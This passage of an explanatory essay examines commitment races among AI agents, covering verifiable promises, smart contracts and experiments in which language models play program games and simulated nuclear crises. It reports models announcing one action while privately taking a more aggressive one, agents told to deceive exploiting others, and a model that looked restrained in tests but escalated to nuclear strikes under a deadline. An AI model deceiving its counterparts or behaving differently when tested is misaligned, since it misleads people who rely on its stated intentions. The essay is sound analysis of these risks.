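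Boomerang aims to limit racing to a single race at the very beginning, rather than abolish it. Everything after that would be calm and wouldn't depend on the agents' speed. Agents would have even less reason to hold back from that first race, since an agent that narrowly loses it can withdraw and do no worse than if it had never tried.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Governments and companies usually can't show each other the reasoning behind their decisions, but they can often see whether others have kept a promise. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) ask which safe Pareto improvements are possible with such promises, which courts or concern for reputation could enforce. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Another uses a token game, in which the parties first agree what each combination of otherwise meaningless moves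 will require them to do, then write down their moves.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Each can also claim the whole seaway, including the other's established waters, but neither would do this alone because of the international outrage. But if the countries coordinate, these larger claims allow outcomes with a higher total value. In the token game, the countries write down "announce" or "navy" and then use the larger claims, together with a lottery, to give each country a result at least as good as the one it would otherwise have got.

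| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit this rule; an even chance of the original outcomes for two announcements and two navies gives −4. Because the token game has the same structure as the original, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will make the same choices in it. If so, both are at least as well off as in the original game, whatever they choose, and neither has to inspect the other's government.

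A clash is still possible, because two countries that both write down "navy" have agreed to an even chance of a real war. Something has to make them honor the agreement, and they have to sign it before either sends its ships. A country confident of getting there first has little reason to sign, since it gets 5 either way.

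## Whether AI agents can bind themselves as the model assumes

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may fare worse than people partly because an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. But unlike a driver who throws the steering wheel out of a moving car, an AI that can alter its code can often reverse the change, perhaps in seconds. To bind itself, it would also have to give up the power to make further changes, or change its goals so that it no longer wanted to undo the commitment. Even then, its owners might retrain or replace it. The commitment also gives the AI no advantage in a negotiation unless the other side learns of it and believes it will last.

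AI agents could race to commit even if they found it only fairly hard to change their minds and were only fairly predictable to each other. In the earlier example of two agents dividing ten units, commitments that hold only 60% of the time cause as many deadlocks as unbreakable ones. In the games with imperfect observation, a player gained by committing if the other side had a 70% to 80% chance of seeing the commitment.

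### How an AI might make itself predictable

Leskelä surveyed the possible methods in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020). She defines commitment ability as how well an agent can get others to share its expectations of its own behavior. These expectations can be probabilistic and depend on what others do. An agent that will keep a promise 70% of the time, and whose partners believe exactly that, has excellent commitment ability in her sense, even though it may well break the promise. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts for automated agents rest on a similar view, since both parties know that either may leave by paying a penalty.

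Leskelä looked for a method that would work for many kinds of commitment, wouldn't depend on one way of building AI, and wouldn't require the agents to give up more than they gained. None of her candidates clearly meets all three requirements.

The oldest idea is that AI systems could read each other's source code, as in program games. Leskelä thinks this suits elegantly designed minds better than the trained neural networks behind recent progress, which may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. AI systems could even be worse than people at showing that they are honest, because separately trained systems lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted people to living together. More advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others trust them more. But an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before the redesign, and a more capable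 agent might hide its intentions in ways a weaker one wouldn't think to check.

If AI systems develop in this order, Kokotajlo's argument is somewhat weaker. The race he fears is most dangerous when agents bind themselves before they understand bargaining, but on this account the first superhuman systems would be bad at making credible commitments. They might have time to study the problem before they could gain much by going first. They could still bind themselves in ways nobody else could verify, which would risk deadlock without gaining them a first-mover advantage.

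Agents that can't tell whether each other's commitments are sincere could jointly build a much more capable system to judge this. This arbiter would verify commitments but wouldn't punish agents for breaking them. If several equally capable agents built it, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. But Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to make these judgments. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons. The arbiter would also be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the agents it judged became more capable.

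One reader questioned the worm example because, as far as the reader knew, researchers have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths, whereas an AI examining a neural network could have both. This objection weakens the comparison but doesn't establish how much more capable an arbiter would need to be.

A less demanding method uses trust that already exists. Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can then make agreements through B, even though they can't judge each other directly. But agents can't easily create such links where none exist, and Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to practical scenarios shaky. Long chains would also be unreliable. If each link were 90% reliable and failed independently, a chain of four links would hold only about 66% of the time.

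Automatic devices avoid the problem of reading a complicated mind because they are simple enough for outsiders to understand. Leskelä's forum version of the survey, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the example of Soviet control systems that could presumably launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone. Companies do something similar when they make irreversible investments, as do armies when they mobilize troops who would be too expensive to recall. These devices are close to a steering wheel thrown out of a window, but they can't encode a complicated agreement, and they may go off by mistake. Unusual weather, for instance, has contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons. The agent that installs such a device may also have arranged a way around it.

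An agent can also appoint a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. A company might reward a manager for staying in a market regardless of profit, so that competitors expect the manager to fight them even at a loss. But the company has to convince its competitors that it won't change the manager's incentives, and an AI delegate may be as hard to interpret as the AI that appointed it. The agent might solve this by training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that AI systems might deploy subagents that have to follow instructions others can audit.

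Finally, agents that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for keeping their word. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that this may fail when the stakes rise over time. Most agents would rather be honest while little is at stake, whatever they plan to do later, so their early honesty is weak evidence that they will keep their word later. If the competition becomes intense enough for one agent to eliminate the others, there may be no one left to punish it for breaking its word.

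A commenter replied that if early honesty proved little, fewer dishonest agents would bother with it, making it better evidence. The commenter also thought agents could use their early dealings to split important matters into many small decisions, so that no single betrayal would be worth much. Both replies are plausible, but the second works only if the agents begin cooperating before anyone can gain a decisive advantage.

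### Why threats may be harder to verify than promises

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that cooperative commitments seem much easier to make credible than threats. Most of the methods for making a commitment credible need some help from the other side. A partner who hopes to gain from an agreement has a reason to help build an arbiter or study a delegate's training, but the intended victim of a threat has little reason to join a burdensome process that would only make the threat more effective. Human institutions show the same asymmetry. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract that binds him to kill the hostages if his demands aren't met.

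This is a good reason to expect AI systems to find extortion harder than it is in the simple model of a commitment race. It goes further than the earlier point about refusing to look, because the victim doesn't have to avoid the evidence. The threat remains unverified as long as the victim does nothing.

The argument assumes that a threatener will hold back if it can't prove it is bound. An agent could still bind itself and hope the victim believes it. Leskelä considers this unwise, but an overconfident agent might do it anyway. If the victim thinks the threat might be real, checking may be worth the effort.

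She also makes an exception for crude automatic devices. They work well for destructive threats because a victim can understand them without help, but they are poorly suited to complicated voluntary agreements. So while crude devices are the only reliable ones, the asymmetry could reverse, making it easier for agents to threaten each other than to trade.

Demands for a share of a prize fall between promises and threats. Bob doesn't want Alice to commit to taking 80%, but he does want a deal. He would rather know about her commitment than deadlock with her by accident, so he has some reason to verify it. The advantage of cooperative commitments is probably smaller in this kind of bargaining than in outright extortion.

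### Testing a network instead of reading it

Two commenters on the survey thought AI systems might be able to trust each other without understanding how each other's minds work. One imagined two neural networks of roughly human intelligence that exchange code. Neither can tell from the code whether the other plans a betrayal, but each can run a copy of the other through invented situations, including one where the copy could betray its partner, and see what it does.

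The other commenter thought that inspecting an advanced network might be easier than hiding intentions inside one. They had previously believed that this wouldn't matter in practice, because an agent could pass the inspection and then modify itself or hand over to a successor. They later came to think that in some situations an agent could solve this problem by committing, for instance through a blockchain, to use the network that the other side had tested.

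This proposal separates two problems that the phrase "altering its code" combines. The test shows how a particular network behaves, and the outside commitment ensures that the agent will keep using it. If both work, nobody has to understand the network. But a network may behave differently in situations the tester didn't think of, and it may be able to tell an invented situation from a real one. The outside commitment also depends on how reliably devices such as blockchains work in practice.

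### What smart contracts can bind

Software agents can already bind themselves with smart contracts, which run automatically on a blockchain. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten units, and Alice deposits three units in a contract that will destroy them if she accepts less than eight. If Bob has also committed to demanding eight, giving way would gain her two units but lose her the three she deposited, so she will stand firm. She doesn't have to change anything about her own mind, and Bob can read the contract without her help.

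A public contract of this kind is a crude automatic device in Leskelä's sense, and it could enforce a threat as easily as a promise. It could also make deadlock less likely. If everyone had to register their demands on the same blockchain, and the contract rejected any demand incompatible with an earlier one, two agents couldn't both commit to demanding eight, but they would then compete to register first.

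*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) examines how such devices fail when agents have a lot to gain by cheating. It draws on blockchain financial markets, where incentives range from millions to billions of dollars. Most research on cooperation between AI systems lacks this kind of evidence about commitments between programs when real money is at stake.

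The order of commitments is one weak point. Block producers, who add entries to a blockchain, decide which transactions to include and in what order. They can see a pending transaction, simulate its effects, and insert their own just before or after it to make a profit. In the ten-unit example, each agent would pay up to six units to register first rather than second. A producer who knew this could capture much of what the agents were bargaining over. The agents would still race, but they would compete with money as well as speed.

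An agent might also block its rival's commitment. Sun and colleagues expect agents to try to commit first and take most of the gains, for instance by flooding a network with traffic so that other agents' commitments don't arrive. They point to earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. These agents found a first-mover advantage through training, without needing a theory of bargaining. But the others accepted the contracts, so the experiments are evidence of lopsided agreements rather than deadlock.

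A contract also depends on information from people or programs. If the ten units are digital tokens that the contract itself distributes, it can detect that Alice has accepted less than eight. If they are barrels of oil, someone has to report what she accepted, and she could bribe that person. Sun and colleagues describe a similar risk when an agent keeps its internal settings private and relies on a go-between to vouch for them. The go-between can take a bribe to give a false report, and perhaps no single agent could prove that it lied.

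Cryptographic proofs can reduce the need for trust by showing that an agent ran a particular program, but they take a lot of computing. In 2023, the available methods could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and they made the network take 10 to 20 times longer to run. Sun and colleagues expected large improvements. The more common approach, which took less computing, was to monitor agents and penalize any that broke their commitments. This works badly when cheating occasionally brings in far more than the penalty, and they mention an exploit of this kind that caused $20 million in losses.

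These failures don't rule out a race. Alice's deposit only has to be larger than what she would gain by giving way, and markets have used similar penalties at scale. But a smart contract can bind an agent only through the assets or actions that the contract controls. It can take an AI's deposit if the AI surrenders, but it can't make the AI go to war, and an agent with enough at stake would give up the deposit. This is a much weaker commitment than the ones the two AGIs make in Kokotajlo's story.

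### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test program games that were once purely theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. For each of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the model had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

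The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it was probably following the programs' logic and not just recognizing famous programs.

An error rate of 12% might be low enough to preserve a first-mover advantage. In the earlier game between a leader and a follower, committing could still be advantageous when up to 25% of reports were false. But the 239 programs came from a public library, and the programmers weren't trying to mislead an opponent with something at stake. The models also found it harder to predict programs that made random choices. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers at random, which can deter others only if they recognize it.

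Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After each ten-round match, the agents saw their opponents' code and could write new programs. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten separate runs of ten matches, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

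The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. All types tended to do best against the cooperative agents, which lost a modest amount to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their own payoff took over.

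The agents made less use of conditional commitments as they gained experience. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The agents looked at how earlier matches had gone and rewrote their programs. Another language model classified only about 10% of the programs from later matches as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Agents that can revise their programs after every match may have little need to prepare for every opponent in advance. They couldn't revise their programs in a single high-stakes encounter, so the first match is probably the best guide to how they would behave in one.

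The experiment can't show whether agents would race to commit, because the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike Chicken, gives them no reason to. In each round of this experiment, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If Alice visibly commits to defecting, Bob's best response is to defect too, and she gets 1 instead of 3.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested language models in a setting closer to Chicken. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear power in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

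Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over. They could also issue conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

The table shows how often each model's action matched its announcement.

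| Model | Matched | More aggressive than announced | Less aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne found that the models often reasoned explicitly about commitment in private, doing so in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. But announcing a commitment in a text exchange doesn't bind a model. It can still choose any action on the same turn, and if it breaks its word it loses only some credibility with its opponent. These results show how models bluff and judge bluffs, but not what they would do with a device that removed their options.

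Claude's behaviour fits the warning about reputation. Its relatively mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 60% to 70% of its more violent actions went further than it had announced. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Payne gave each option a number and counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement. Announcing a formal protest (3 points) and then sending troops across the border (50 points) therefore counted as a match. The nuclear options were much further apart, so even a small step beyond an announcement counted as a mismatch.

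Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of 285 conditional threats (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, yet their success rates were almost the same. The 27% may overstate the threats' effect, since an opponent may de-escalate for other reasons. When a model used a tactical nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated even less often, in 14% or 18% of cases by the paper's two different counts.

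No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took, returning to its pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of all choices. On the surface, this looks like strong evidence against Kokotajlo's assumption that agents give way to commitments.

The rules of the simulation make it much weaker evidence. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who expected a violent attack would therefore lose territory by yielding and could limit the loss by matching the attack. Fighting damaged both sides' forces, but the side with more territory still won. In Chicken, by contrast, two players who stand firm get the worst outcome. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would be disastrous, for example because their allies would desert them.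 Models that refuse to yield under these conditions might still swerve when a crash is worse than losing.

In one scenario, the models faced pressure to move first, as in a commitment race. They were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In one game, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude reasoned that the intelligence about an imminent attack might be wrong, so it began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions and waiting for better information. It eventually won. These different responses to the same warning make it harder to assume that AI systems will all reason alike.

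The side the simulation designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Payne calls this a modest but consistent first-mover advantage, though a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time. Both sides also chose their actions simultaneously, so the aggressor didn't actually move first.

Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can accelerate a conflict. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without either going beyond a warning that it was considering nuclear weapons. With only one game per pairing, the results show little more than that credibility can make either aggression or restraint easier to predict.

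GPT-5.2's behaviour also shows how hard it is to test a network before trusting it, since anyone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have expected too much restraint in games with one. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Opponents that relied on its record of restraint made serious mistakes. In one game, Gemini dismissed its warnings as a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a major nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change.

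Better reasoning about bargaining might help AI agents avoid commitments they would regret. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they can help with some of the work. It plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later, but it thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems. It is also unsure how much it can learn about future models from the behaviour of current ones.

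A direct test of the race would let language models really bind themselves, for example with a tool that deletes some of their options or a deposit they lose if they give way. They would play a game in which the best response to a committed opponent is to yield, and each side would learn of the other's commitments only after a delay. Researchers could then see whether models commit before they have studied the problem, and what they demand. Because language models learn from human writing, they might insist on an equal split, as most of Chlaß and Miettinen's human subjects did, but they might also have learned that the driver who throws away the steering wheel wins a game of chicken.
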